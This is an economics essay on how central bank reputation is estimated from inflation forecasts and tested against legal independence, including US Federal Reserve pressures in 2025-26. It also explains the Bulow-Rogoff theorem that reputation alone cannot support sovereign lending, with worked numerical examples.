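Economists can estimate a central bank's reputation from past inflation forecasts, which depend on it. King and Lu use the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected American inflation forecasts every quarter since late 1968, to estimate how likely people thought it was that the policymaker was committed. Their estimate falls from about 0.7 in 1969 to nearly zero at the end of 1980, then rises above 0.8 after 2000. Throughout those years, the law let presidents dismiss Federal Reserve governors only for cause. If the estimate is right, public trust collapsed and recovered while this legal protection stayed the same.

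### Reading reputation from forecasts

King and Lu compare inflation forecasts for one quarter ahead with those for three quarters ahead. In their model, a jump in oil prices raises inflation temporarily, so it raises the nearer forecast more than the later one. A loss of reputation lasts much longer and raises both. If forecasters expect 8 per cent next quarter but 6 per cent two quarters after that, the inflation looks largely temporary. If they expect 8 per cent at both dates, they probably doubt the policymaker. King and Lu apply this reasoning to every quarter up to autumn 2024 with a statistical filter, a procedure that estimates unobserved quantities from observed ones.

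King and Lu can check their results against actual inflation because the filter doesn't use it. The inflation series they reconstruct from the forecasts has a mean squared error of 1.32, compared with 1.58 for the forecasters' own predictions one quarter ahead. The check isn't fully independent, because King and Lu chose the model's parameters so that a known opportunist would produce inflation of about 8 per cent, enough to match the 1970s. Their estimate for 1975 also draws on forecasts from later years, though they report that a version without those later forecasts fits closely too.

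An earlier version, *The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation* (King and Lu, 2021), compares actual inflation with what each type of policymaker would have aimed for. Before 1981, inflation was on average 0.13 percentage points above the opportunist's aim and 1.5 points above the committed policymaker's. From 1981 to 2005, it was within 0.02 points of the committed policymaker's aim and one point below the opportunist's. Forecasters predicted too little inflation for most of the 1970s and too much after 1980. Barro's model predicts the second error when people doubt a committed policymaker.

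### The Volcker disinflation

Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979 and announced a new way of controlling the money supply that October. But King and Lu date the switch to a committed policymaker to early 1981, when Ronald Reagan became president, and they acknowledge that this date is controversial. They estimate that Volcker's reputation was below 0.1 in 1981, above 0.4 by the end of the recession that followed, and above 0.6 by 1987. Inflation in their model falls from about 10 per cent to 4 per cent by the end of the recession. The theory predicts a recession when people doubt the policymaker, and one did occur, with unemployment reaching 10.8 per cent in late 1982. However, a severe monetary squeeze could have caused a recession even if people had trusted Volcker.

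To test whether the wish to earn trust mattered, King and Lu rerun these years with a committed policymaker who ignores how his policy affects people's beliefs. His reputation stays near 0.2 for a long time, and inflation falls much more slowly than it did in reality. In the main version of the model, the committed policymaker aims for inflation in 1981 and 1982 that is two to three points below what an opportunist would choose, so people can easily tell the two apart. In a different experiment, the 2021 version of the paper holds reputation at 0.6 throughout. The model then badly underestimates the inflation of the 1970s and the inflation that remained in the early 1980s.

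These experiments show that reputation has a large effect in the model, but other models may fit the same history. King and Lu therefore also test their account on ten-year forecasts, which the filter doesn't use. Between late 1991 and mid-2024, forecasters raised their ten-year forecast by only about 0.04 points on average when inflation turned out one percentage point higher than they had thought. The model implies that this response should be strongest when reputation is fairly low but not negligible, because the two types then behave very differently and people are still unsure which one they face. Allowing for this raises the share of the variation that the regression explains from 16 to 25 per cent. That is a real improvement, but King and Lu derive their measure of reputation in this test from the ten-year forecasts themselves, and the period begins after Volcker had left.

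### What else could explain the same history

King and Lu allow only two types of policymaker, and they use "policymaker" to mean everyone who influences inflation, including the White House. The rise in reputation after 1981 could therefore mean that people trusted Volcker, or that they expected Reagan to leave him alone. The model has no variable for legal protection. Because the law stayed the same, it can't by itself explain why trust changed, but trust may not have recovered without it. If the president could have dismissed Volcker at will, Volcker might not have lasted through the recession.

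Other economists explain inflation in the same decades without appealing to commitment. *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* (Primiceri 2006) attributes it to changes in policymakers' beliefs about the economy. On this view, the Federal Reserve of the 1970s made honest mistakes and later learned from them. In *Keeping up with the Curve* (Menon 2025), the public learns about the economy and about how much weight policymakers give to their different goals. Policymakers choose the best policy available, but people suspect that their preferences are shifting. Expected inflation could then fall because people think the central bank dislikes inflation more, as with Vickers's dry policymaker, even if they don't think it has become better able to bind itself.

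The basic inflation game predicts that inflation will rise when the natural rate of unemployment does, because surprise inflation then becomes more tempting. As King and Lu note in the 2021 version, Peter Ireland found that inflation and unemployment moved together over long periods roughly as predicted, but his statistical tests rejected the model's more detailed predictions. Andrew Levin and John Taylor found that the timing of changes in inflation and the natural rate didn't fit this prediction. King and Lu's model avoids this objection because it doesn't need the natural rate to change. In their model, inflation can build up slowly while people still trust an opportunist, and oil shocks can speed up the loss of trust.

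### Does independence make disinflation cheaper?

If people believe a central bank's promise before it acts, the bank should be able to reduce inflation with less unemployment. Economists test for this credibility bonus with the sacrifice ratio. This is the output lost during a disinflation, as a percentage of one year's output, divided by the fall in inflation in percentage points. A country that loses 8 per cent of a year's output to bring inflation down from 10 to 6 per cent has a ratio of 2.

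Laurence Ball calculated the sacrifice ratio for 65 disinflations in industrial countries in *What Determines the Sacrifice Ratio?* (1994). The ratio was lower when inflation fell quickly and when wages were more flexible. Adam Posen looked for the credibility bonus in 17 industrial countries in *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility* (1995). Countries whose central banks had more legal independence did not lose less output during disinflation, even after he allowed for differences in wage contracts. Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer had found in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994) that output losses tended to be larger in those countries. Announcing an inflation target doesn't seem to have helped much either. Ben Bernanke and three co-authors concluded in *Inflation Targeting* (1999) that the first countries to adopt targets reduced inflation with about the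 usual loss of output.

A high sacrifice ratio doesn't prove that people distrusted the bank. Workers and firms sign longer contracts when inflation has been low and steady for years, and long contracts increase the output lost in any later disinflation. A central bank could therefore have a high ratio because people have long trusted it. Posen allows for wage contracts, which deals with part of this problem, but measures of contract length are crude.

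These studies come closer than any other historical evidence to separating law from reputation, because they measure a central bank's independence by its statutes, such as the rules on how long the governor serves and who can dismiss him. They suggest that passing a law doesn't by itself convince the people who set wages. They provide much less evidence about the reputation a bank earns through its conduct, which statutes don't record.

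The evidence on average inflation is more favourable to independence. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and grew about as fast as the others. But both the independence and the low inflation may have come from the public's dislike of inflation. German voters who remembered hyperinflation had reason to want an independent central bank, and even without one they would have punished a government that caused inflation. Posen similarly argues that banks and other financial firms lobby both for low inflation and for the institutions that deliver it. Causation could also run the other way, since a government that doesn't want to inflate gives up very little by making its central bank independent.

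The evidence on inflation targets has a related weakness. In *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2003), Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven industrial countries that adopted targets with thirteen that didn't. Inflation fell further in the countries with targets, but it had started higher there, and unusually high inflation tends to fall back towards the average anyway. Once Ball and Sheridan allowed for the different starting points, they found no clear benefit from targets.

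### Could the European Central Bank inherit a reputation?

The European Central Bank (ECB) took over monetary policy for eleven countries in January 1999 with no track record. Six months earlier, Illing (1998) wrote in *Gradualism vs Cold Turkey* that the ECB couldn't simply inherit the reputation that Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had built over fifty years, even though the ECB's founding treaty copied many of the German rules. The Bundesbank could miss its targets for money growth without alarming anybody, but Illing expected a new bank to find a miss much harder to justify.

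In Illing's model, the public doesn't know how far the bank wants to push output above its natural level. Suppose the bank doesn't want to push it up at all, but people expect 4 per cent inflation. With no reputation to build, the bank would choose 2 per cent, because going straight to zero would double the fall in output. Earlier work by Jon Faust and Lars Svensson had therefore predicted that a bank with little credibility would bring inflation down gradually. Illing showed that this result depends on people revising their beliefs by a fixed linear formula. If people instead think strategically and can see policy clearly, a tough bank may do better by starting with falling prices and a recession.

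The ECB did neither. In April 1999, with inflation at about 1 per cent, it cut its main interest rate from 3 to 2.5 per cent. Inflation in the euro area averaged about 2 per cent over the next ten years, and from the start professional forecasters expected inflation five years ahead to be a little under 2 per cent. So the bank didn't need to cause a recession to win their trust, and Illing's fear that it would try to cause one proved unfounded.

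The ECB seems to have inherited the Bundesbank's reputation, but it also received very strong legal protection. Its member states can change the treaty only if they all agree, while the German parliament could have amended the Bundesbank's statute by ordinary legislation. The countries that joined had also reduced their inflation to qualify. Forecasters could have expected 2 per cent because they trusted the Bundesbank's successor, because they trusted the treaty, or because inflation was low almost everywhere in 1999. King and Lu assume that a new American policymaker inherits his predecessor's reputation nine times out of ten and admit that they have little evidence for the figure. The ECB's start can't provide that evidence, because the bank gained its legal protection at the same time as any reputation it inherited.

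### Expectations after 2021

The inflation that followed the COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test of central bank reputation than the ECB's quiet start. In June 2022, American consumer prices were 9.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. Consumers surveyed that month by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York expected inflation of 6.8 per cent over the next year, but only 3.6 per cent three years ahead. By June 2023, inflation had fallen to 3 per cent, and consumers expected 3.8 per cent over the next year and 3 per cent three years ahead. Unemployment was 3.6 per cent in both months, whereas a similar fall in inflation under Volcker came with a deep recession.

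Gagnon and Rose, in *Why did inflation rise and fall so rapidly?*, credit the speed of the fall partly to the credibility of the Federal Reserve's commitment to low inflation. They attribute the rise to pandemic disruption, a surge in commodity prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and strong monetary and fiscal stimulus. Some of those causes faded on their own, and that would have lowered inflation with little loss of output or jobs whether or not people trusted the central bank. But supply shocks can't fully explain the difference from the 1970s, because oil prices also rose sharply then and expected inflation kept climbing. The Federal Reserve also responded differently this time, raising its interest rate by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and July 2023, so people didn't have to rely on its past record alone.

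The rules on dismissing governors were the same in 2022 as in the 1970s, so they can't explain why inflation expectations differed so much between the two periods. Reputation is a plausible explanation, as are a faster policy response and luck with supply.

Inflation then stopped falling before it reached the target. By late 2026 it had been above 2 per cent for 67 months in a row, according to The Business Times' *Time for Warsh to be himself*, an opinion column that urges higher interest rates. El Cronista's *Kevin Warsh y el fantasma de 2018 que vuelve a amenazar* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of inflation reached 3.8 per cent in October 2026, or 3.3 per cent without food and energy.

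In a model like King and Lu's, a long run of small overshoots can badly damage a central bank's reputation. Suppose a committed policymaker would aim for 2 per cent and an opportunist for 2.5, random errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and people start out 80 per cent sure the policymaker is committed. One quarter with inflation at 3.3 per cent lowers their confidence to 74 per cent, and four in a row lower it to 48. People will lose less confidence if they can see an oil shock that explains the overshoot, but the October figures show that energy isn't the only cause.

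### The pressure on the Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

In his second term, President Trump has repeatedly called for lower interest rates. In August 2025 he tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud before she took office, which she denies. No president had ever removed a governor. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay while her lawsuit continues. According to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Trump had not given her the procedural protections the statute requires.

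The ruling protects governors less than the result might suggest. The court didn't decide whether the allegations, if true, would be sufficient cause to remove Cook, and a footnote allows Trump to try again if he gives her notice and a chance to respond, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reports in *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*. In October he set up a committee of three administration officials to examine the allegations. Cook has refused to attend its hearing, which is scheduled for 14 December according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). On the day of the Cook ruling, the court also held that presidents may dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, describes the Federal Reserve as the one important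 exception.

The administration has also put pressure on the Federal Reserve through a Justice Department criminal investigation into the cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, called the investigation an attempt to intimidate the bank. A judge halted the subpoenas, and the investigation ended in April 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *فوز الديمقراطيين يحدّ من نفوذ ترمب في «الفيدرالي»*. Powell stopped being chairman in May but has stayed on the board as a governor because of the attacks on the Fed. The Senate voted 54 to 45 to confirm Trump's choice, Kevin Warsh, as his successor.

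Trump's appointees are one seat short of a majority on the Fed's seven-member board (Hindustan Times, *The Democratic surge will cap Trump's reach at the Fed*). The Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, and Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, expects them to block nominees they consider too close to the administration. This protection comes from an election, not from the bank's reputation or the rule about dismissal, and another election could remove it.

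In September 2026, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75 and 4 per cent, the first rise in more than three years. The rise is some evidence of the bank's political independence, because a chairman who just did what Trump wanted would not have raised rates. Mint's *The midterms give Fed more room to raise rates* takes it as proof, but with inflation well above 3 per cent and bond yields rising, an opportunistic chairman might well have raised rates too.

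### What bond yields can and cannot show

The yield on a ten-year government bond combines the interest rate investors expect after inflation, the inflation they expect, and an extra return for risk. A loss of trust in the central bank can raise the last two. By early December 2026 the ten-year yield was above 5 per cent, according to *Fed-Zinserhöhung am 9. Dezember* (2026), an article on a German investment site, but that figure alone doesn't show which of the three parts had risen.

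Warsh has given two other explanations for rising yields. He has stopped giving guidance about future interest rates, and in July he accepted that this might have helped push market rates up (Campbell, 2026, *Warsh welcomes yield spikes as 'change for the better'*). After the September meeting he attributed them to a strong economy (Campbell, 2026, *Warsh: Rising bond yields a sign of strong U.S. economy*). Investors who expect faster growth demand a higher return even if they trust the central bank completely. Comparing ordinary bonds with bonds whose payments rise with inflation would help separate these explanations, though the gap between their yields still includes a premium for risk.

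In *Is Kevin Warsh a Dove or a Hawk?*, Brooks (2026) thinks the bond market explains Warsh's changes of direction better than the inflation figures do. Warsh sounded relaxed about inflation on 29 July, and long-term yields rose. He sounded much tougher in late August, and the September rise followed. By late October, after bond market conditions had changed, he sounded relaxed again. If Brooks is right, investors punished a soft tone within weeks and the bank responded, which is close to Barro and Gordon's idea of reputation as punishment. It would also mean that the restraint weakens whenever yields fall for an unrelated reason.

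Studies of market prices in the minutes around a political event avoid some of these problems, because little else is likely to happen in that time. In *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (2023), Francesco Bianchi and colleagues studied Trump's tweets criticising the Federal Reserve during his first term. The tweets lowered the interest rate that traders expected the bank to set, and the effect was larger for dates further ahead. Traders apparently thought the pressure would partly work, even though the law protected the governors. Long-term bond yields also fell. They should have risen if traders had mainly feared lasting inflation, so the tweets seem to have changed expectations about interest rates without obviously damaging the bank's long-run reputation.

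That result may not carry over to 2025 and 2026, when Trump went beyond criticism and tried to dismiss a governor. A window of a few minutes is also too short to show trust wearing away over years. Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) covers a much longer period, using records of personal contact between presidents and Federal Reserve officials. Contact was unusually frequent under Richard Nixon, who wanted easier policy before the 1972 election. Drechsel finds that political pressure raises prices persistently and does little for output, much like discretion in the inflation game. Nixon never dismissed the chairman, Arthur Burns, so the legal protection against dismissal remained intact throughout.

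## Can reputation alone support sovereign lending? The Bulow–Rogoff theorem

A central bank that loses the public's trust can't get low expected inflation from anyone else, but a government that defaults on foreign lenders may be able to replace their services with equally good ones from someone who doesn't care about its past. In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) used this possibility to prove that, under conditions they consider fairly general, lenders can't count on a small country to repay just to protect its reputation, however patient the country is.

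### Why a country might repay

Bulow and Rogoff attacked a theory by Eaton and Gersovitz. In their model, a country's income rises and falls with harvests and export prices, but its people would rather consume a steady amount. So the country borrows in bad years and repays in good ones. If it ever refuses to repay, lenders never lend to it again, and its people's consumption rises and falls with its income.

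Eaton and Gersovitz describe a country whose income alternates between a high and a low value, say 300 and 100. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, if the country borrows 100 in each poor year and repays 110 in the next rich one, it consumes 200 in poor years and 190 in rich ones. If it defaults in a rich year and can neither borrow nor save afterwards, it consumes 300 in rich years and 100 in poor ones.

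Let welfare be the logarithm of consumption, so that a given percentage change matters equally at every level. Default raises consumption in the rich year from 190 to 300, a gain of ln(300/190), or 0.46. A year later it lowers consumption from 200 to 100, a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, which is 0.63 when discounted at 10 per cent. The discounted loss exceeds the gain, and both recur every two years, so the country is better off repaying. It would default only if it discounted the future at more than about 52 per cent a year.

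A larger loan makes default more tempting, because the country keeps more by not repaying. Lenders therefore lend no more than the country would still choose to repay. The table shows this limit for three countries with the same average income, assuming that each borrows the same amount in every poor year.

| Income in rich and poor years | Loan the country would like | Largest loan it would repay |
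|---|---|---|
| 300 and 100 | 95 | 157 |
| 250 and 150 | 48 | 60 |
| 220 and 180 | 19 | 2 |

The country with the most variable income can borrow all it wants, because exclusion would hurt it badly. The one with the steadiest income would like to borrow 19 but can get only 2. It would be better off if it could bind itself to repay, because it could then borrow the other 17.

The threat of exclusion works only on a country that expects to need loans again. Eaton and colleagues point out that a country borrowing to build up industry eventually stops needing them. Once it has enough capital that another factory would earn no more than the interest on the loan, it has only repayments left to make, so it defaults. Lenders foresee this, so the arrangement unravels from the last loan back to the first, as the inflation game does when everybody knows its last year. Eaton and Gersovitz add that fast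 growth makes a country keener to borrow but may also make it less trustworthy.

A country with uncertain income may have several bad years in a row, and a loan may fall due when repaying it hurts most. Lenders can lend so little that the country always repays, or charge extra interest to cover the years when it doesn't. They can also postpone repayment until income recovers, but then they must be able to tell bad luck from bad management. Charging a defaulter a higher interest rate on new loans doesn't deter default, because a country that doesn't intend to repay doesn't mind what rate it promises.

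Lenders must also be willing to carry out the threat. Eaton and colleagues argue that this is easy when lenders compete, because they earn no more on the loan than they could elsewhere and so lose nothing by refusing a defaulter.

### What changes when a defaulter can save

Exclusion from borrowing hurts the defaulter in the example because the country then consumes only 100 in every poor year. Suppose the country can deposit money in a foreign bank that pays 10 per cent interest. In the rich year it keeps the 110 it owes and deposits 90.91. A year later it withdraws 100, exactly what lenders would have lent it, and in the next rich year it deposits 90.91 again.

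| | Consumption in rich years | Consumption in poor years |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows and repays | 190 | 200 |
| Defaults and cannot save | 300 | 100 |
| Defaults and saves | 209.09 | 200 |

By defaulting, the country gains 19.09 in every rich year and loses nothing in poor ones. The present value of these gains is 110, the full amount of the debt it refused to pay. Lenders have carried out their threat to cut it off forever, but it no longer needs to borrow from them.

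Lowering the credit ceiling doesn't prevent default. For a loan of any size, the defaulter can deposit about 83 per cent of what it would have repaid and have the same amount to spend in the next poor year. Default is therefore always profitable, and lenders who foresee this never lend. In Barro and Gordon's model, a patient government keeps inflation low because breaking its promise would make later years worse. A government that can save after defaulting faces no such loss, so it has no reason to repay, however patient it is.

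Eaton and Gersovitz had thought that a defaulter would find it hard to save, because creditors might confiscate its foreign assets and it might have to rely on reserves such as gold, which earn no interest. But in this example, even gold would make defaulting better than repaying. If the country stores gold worth 100 in each rich year and sells it in the next poor one, it consumes 200 every year. Gold is a worse substitute for loans when poor years come at random, because several in a row would use up the stock.

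### The theorem and its proof

Bulow and Rogoff set out the general argument in a 1988 working paper, *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* In their model, a country too small to affect the world interest rate, r, borrows from competing investors who care only about the average return. A reputation contract is an understanding about how much the country will pay or receive in every possible situation. The contract must never give the country a reason to default. If the country does default, the worst that can happen is that nobody makes such an agreement with it again.

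The country can still use cash-in-advance contracts. It pays A this year and receives G next year. G may depend on what has happened by then but can never be negative, so the country never owes anything. A foreign investor will accept such a contract from anyone, including a known defaulter, if the expected value of G is (1 + r)A.

Let yₜ be the country's income in year t and Pₜ its payment to lenders, which is negative when it receives a loan. Two present values are important:

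- Dₜ, the debt, is the expected value of all payments to lenders from year t onwards.
- Wₜ is the expected value of all the country's income from year t onwards.

Both include the current year. The first theorem is that Dₜ can never be positive under any reputation contract, so lenders never have a claim worth anything.

To prove this, suppose that lenders do have such a claim. It can't be worth more than all the country's income, so there is a smallest fraction k, no greater than 1, for which debt never exceeds kWₜ. The country waits until its debt is as large as it ever gets in relation to Wₜ. It then stops paying and opens an account made up of cash-in-advance contracts. It plans to have this much in the account at the start of each later year:

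Gₜ = kWₜ − Dₜ

The amount is never negative, because k is by definition the highest that the ratio of debt to Wₜ can go. The country therefore never has to borrow. To see what it must pay in, take next year's expected values. Once this year's income and payment have gone, what remains grows at the rate of interest, so the expected value of Wₜ₊₁ is (1 + r)(Wₜ − yₜ) and that of Dₜ₊₁ is (1 + r)(Dₜ − Pₜ). To have kWₜ₊₁ − Dₜ₊₁ in the account next year, the country must invest

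Aₜ = k(Wₜ − yₜ) − (Dₜ − Pₜ) = Gₜ + Pₜ − kyₜ

The country already has Gₜ, so it has to add only Pₜ − kyₜ, whereas under the loan contract it would have paid Pₜ. It is therefore better off by kyₜ in every year and every situation, so it should default. This contradicts the assumption that the contract never gives it a reason to default. Therefore k must be zero, and then debt can't be positive.

The figures for the alternating-income country are as follows. Here k is 110/2,252, or about 0.049.

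| | Rich year | Poor year |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to lenders under the loan contract | 110 | −100 |
| Debt, D | 110 | 0 |
| Present value of income, W | 2,252 | 2,148 |
| In the account at the start of the year | 0 | 104.88 |
| Net payment into the account | 95.35 | −104.88 |
| Extra consumption compared with repaying | 14.65 | 4.88 |

The country deposits a little more here than in the simpler plan, so it also gains in poor years. The present value of the extra consumption is again 110.

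### Why the country waits until its debt is largest

An account that starts at zero can replace only loans the country does not need yet. If the country defaulted at the start of a poor year, it would have no savings or loan and would have to live on 100 that year.

A longer cycle shows this more clearly. Suppose that income is 100 for two years and then 300, and that the country borrows 50 in each poor year and repays 115.5 in the rich one. After the first loan it owes 55, but if it defaulted then, it would lose the second loan of 50 and have no savings to replace it. A year later it owes 115.5 and will receive no more loans before it has to repay. If it defaults at that point and deposits 86.78, it can withdraw 50 in each of the next two years. It is then 28.72 better off in every rich year and no worse off in the poor years.

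The country can switch even if the ratio of debt to Wₜ is not exactly at its highest. It can do so as soon as Dₛ is at least k(Wₛ − yₛ), where s is the year of the switch, because its first deposit is then no larger than the payment it avoids. Before that point, the deposit would be larger than the payment.

### Insurance against bad luck

If income follows a fixed cycle, the country needs only a bank account. The theorem also covers unpredictable income, for which the country needs insurance. Suppose each year's income is 300 or 100 with equal probability, regardless of income in earlier years. Under a reputation contract, the country pays foreign investors 50 in every good year and receives 50 from them in every bad one.

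In a good year, the country can withhold the 50 it owes and use 45.45 of it to buy a contract that pays 100 next year if that year is bad and nothing if it is good. The price is fair because the expected payout is 50, which is worth 45.45 when discounted at 10 per cent. If the next year is good, the country buys the same contract again, spending 45.45 instead of 50. If it is bad, the country collects 100, spends 45.45 on a new contract and has 54.55 left instead of 50. It gains 4.55 every year, and its income is as well insured as before.

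This proof makes hardly any assumptions about the country's preferences. Because the country ends up with more in every year, it doesn't matter how much people dislike fluctuations or how heavily they discount the future. It also doesn't matter why lenders would distrust a defaulter. They may be carrying out an expected punishment, or they may have learned something about the borrower's preferences. But they must be sure that the borrower prefers more to less, which excludes the committed type in Barro's model of inflation, who would keep his promise even if breaking it gave him more in every year.

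### Debt that rests on direct sanctions

Besides refusing new loans, creditors might be able to seize a defaulter's goods in foreign ports or persuade their own government to restrict trade with the defaulter. Bulow and Rogoff's second theorem shows that, when lending relies on such direct sanctions, a country's debt at any date can't exceed the expected present value of the losses that creditors could inflict on it from then on.

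The proof applies the same argument as the first one to the debt that remains after subtracting the value of the sanctions. If that remainder were ever positive, the country could stop paying, suffer the sanctions, and still come out ahead by using cash-in-advance contracts. So reputation can't support any debt beyond the value of the sanctions.

In the alternating-income example, the country owes 110 at the start of each rich year. Sanctions that took 10 from it every year, beginning at once, would have a present value of 110, so weaker sanctions could not support that debt. If creditors could take only 5 a year, the country could owe at most 55, and so borrow at most 50 in each poor year. Even a century of repayment would not raise this limit, because a good record gives creditors no additional way to punish the country.

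This makes the second theorem more damaging to the reputation theory than the first, which only rules out loans supported by reputation alone. According to Bulow and Rogoff, reputation also adds nothing to what sanctions can support. In monetary policy, by contrast, reputation and the loss from dismissing a governor can together hold a government to low inflation. Bulow and Rogoff also think the true limit on lending is often below the one in the theorem, because a country in trouble can bargain with its creditors.

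### The seven premises

The argument works only if a defaulter can get from other parties everything its lenders used to provide. This requires several assumptions to hold, and Bulow and Rogoff defend some more fully than others.

1. Lenders compete, so any service that one provides is available from another on the same terms. Bulow and Rogoff admit that a country may gain by staying with bankers who know it. But reputation could then support debt only up to the loss from moving its business elsewhere, and they don't think this is large compared with what most developing countries owe. Eaton and colleagues had suggested that the few big international banks might agree to punish defaulters together. To defeat the theorem, those banks would also have to refuse a defaulter's deposits.

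2. A country can hold safe assets abroad after it defaults. This is the premise that contradicts Eaton and Gersovitz. Bulow and Rogoff's defence is that a pure reputation theory has to accept it, because such a theory assumes that creditors can do nothing except refuse new loans. If creditors can seize a defaulter's deposits, they have a direct sanction, and the second theorem applies. Bulow and Rogoff don't claim that real defaulters can save safely. They think that fear of seizure is the reason countries don't simply default and pay cash in advance. They give a similar answer to models in which a country may buy foreign machinery only with new loans and never with its own reserves, since lenders who could enforce that would be interfering with its trade.

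3. The institutions that take the country's money keep their own promises. A bank that accepted 90.91 this year could gain by keeping it next year, just as the country gained by keeping the loan. Bulow and Rogoff rely on the courts of the bank's own country to prevent this, and they offer little further argument. In their model, then, the law binds those who owe money to the country, but it doesn't bind the country.

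4. The country's future income has a finite present value. Martins-da-Rocha (2014), in *Reputation Debt*, puts this as interest rates being higher than growth rates. Suppose instead that income grew by 3 per cent a year and interest was 2 per cent. A country with a debt of 100 would owe 102 next year and could borrow 103, which is the same share of its larger income. It could go on like this for ever without making a net payment, so it would never have a reason to default. Bulow and Rogoff adopt the premise to exclude schemes of this kind. They say that the proof needs only slight changes if the finite value is that of the whole world's net income instead.

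5. The country can buy assets that pay out in the same circumstances as its old loans did. The contract that paid 100 only after a bad year is an example. In the model that Grossman and Van Huyck present in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988), lenders excuse a default when the country has had bad luck and punish one without a good reason. Lenders might recognise bad luck when no court could verify it, and then the country couldn't buy formal insurance against it. Bulow and Rogoff find it hard to imagine a misfortune that a huge number of potential lenders can see but nobody can write into a contract. They add that much of a small country's bad luck comes from commodity prices, world demand and even weather that affects other countries too, so it can find foreign assets that do well when its own income is low. They concede that the match won't be perfect, and claim that a close one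 leaves room for only a little reputation debt.

6. Investors can see what the country does. If they can't see how much it invests, a default may make them think that it has been neglecting its economy. They would then expect more bad years and charge more for insurance. Bulow and Rogoff accept that their first theorem doesn't directly cover this case. They conjecture that the same reasoning holds, and they doubt that a government knows much about its economy that its main lenders don't, but they leave the question to further research.

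7. Default does no harm outside the country's borrowing. It might, for instance, set off a trade war. Bulow and Rogoff reply that the second theorem then limits the debt to the damage from the trade war, and they say explicitly that they don't deny reputation a role in international relations generally. Cole and Kehoe, who confirm the first theorem for their own model, argue that damage to a country's other relationships can support large loans without any direct sanctions.

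These defences vary in strength. The defence of the second premise is mostly logical and shows that the reputation theory depends on something other than reputation. No fact about bank deposits would change that. The defence of the fifth depends on what financial markets can actually insure, which Bulow and Rogoff do not measure. Their disagreement with Cole and Kehoe over the seventh is partly about words. If a default makes other governments less willing to sign trade agreements, one economist may call the loss a direct penalty and another a loss of reputation, though both would agree on how much the country can borrow.

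### Their own account of why countries pay

If reputation can't support lending, something else has to explain why banks lent developing countries so much in the 1970s and why many of those countries were still paying in the 1980s, though often less than they had promised. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, note that 19 countries rescheduled $136 billion of debt in 1984 alone. In July 1987, banks could sell a dollar of Brazilian government debt for 55 cents and a dollar of Peruvian debt for 11. Those prices suggest investors expected partial payment and further negotiation.

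In their model, creditors' only power is to disrupt the country's trade. Suppose the country produces goods each year that it can sell abroad for 100. If it exports them after defaulting, it loses part of the 100 to seizures and the expense of avoiding them. It could instead keep the goods at home, where they are worth less, or agree to pay the banks something to leave this year's exports alone. The two sides take turns making offers. Delay hurts both of them because the goods deteriorate in storage and each side would rather have its money now.

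Let δ be the rate at which the country's leaders discount the future, r the interest rate, and γ the rate at which stored goods deteriorate. The banks' share of the export revenue is the smallest of three numbers:

- (γ + δ)/(2γ + δ + r), the share they could get by bargaining if the country had no alternative to a deal
- the share of the revenue that the country would lose by keeping its goods at home
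- the share that it would lose by exporting them without a deal

The first number is higher when the country is more impatient than the banks. The other two set a limit, because the country won't pay more to avoid a loss than it would lose. The country can borrow at most the present value of these payments. If δ is 10 per cent and γ and r are both 5 per cent, the first number is 60 per cent, and the results are as follows.

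| Loss from exporting without a deal | Loss from keeping the goods at home | Payment to banks each year | Most the country can borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 10 | 200 |
| 80 | 33 | 33 | 667 |
| 80 | 75 | 60 | 1,200 |

In the last row, creditors could make the country lose at least 75 a year, but they collect only 60. Stronger sanctions wouldn't get them any more, because the country can hold out for better terms. So Bulow and Rogoff think the limit in their second theorem may be too high.

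Creditors never carry out the sanctions in this model. Both sides know what the other will accept, so they agree at once and share what they save by avoiding a dispute. If r unexpectedly rises from 5 to 8 per cent, the payment in the last row falls from 60 to 54, because the banks are more eager to collect their money and lend it elsewhere. The common explanation for the wave of defaults in the early 1980s is that higher rates made debts too expensive to service. Bulow and Rogoff add that the same rise may have strengthened debtors' bargaining position.

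Bulow and Rogoff's case depends on creditors being able to do serious damage to a defaulter, and they cite legal changes that made this easier. Laws passed in the United States in 1976 and Britain in 1978 limited foreign governments' immunity from lawsuits over their commercial dealings. Most loan contracts with developing countries then included a clause waiving the borrower's immunity. The two sides bargained hard over the details, which they would have had little reason to do if the courts could do nothing to a defaulter. Creditors can also cut off the short-term credit that pays for goods in transit. Officials in Peru estimated that evading sanctions after a total default would consume 10 to 15 per cent of the value of the country's trade.

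Bulow and Rogoff calculate that, for Argentina, Brazil and Mexico together, trade disruption worth less than 3 per cent of national income would hurt more than paying 5 per cent of their foreign debt every year. So fairly modest sanctions could explain the payments that banks were receiving. But they acknowledge that such estimates are few and imprecise. Debtors and creditors normally reach a deal before creditors disrupt any trade, so economists have hardly any cases in which to measure the damage. The reputation theory has the same difficulty, because lenders don't have to carry out a threat that works.

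The two theories predict different loan contracts. If repayment depended only on reputation, lenders wouldn't care which country's courts had authority over a loan, but if it depends on sanctions, they should insist on the courts of the major creditor countries. Bulow and Rogoff also cite historical studies in which a government's past defaults had little effect on its later borrowing.

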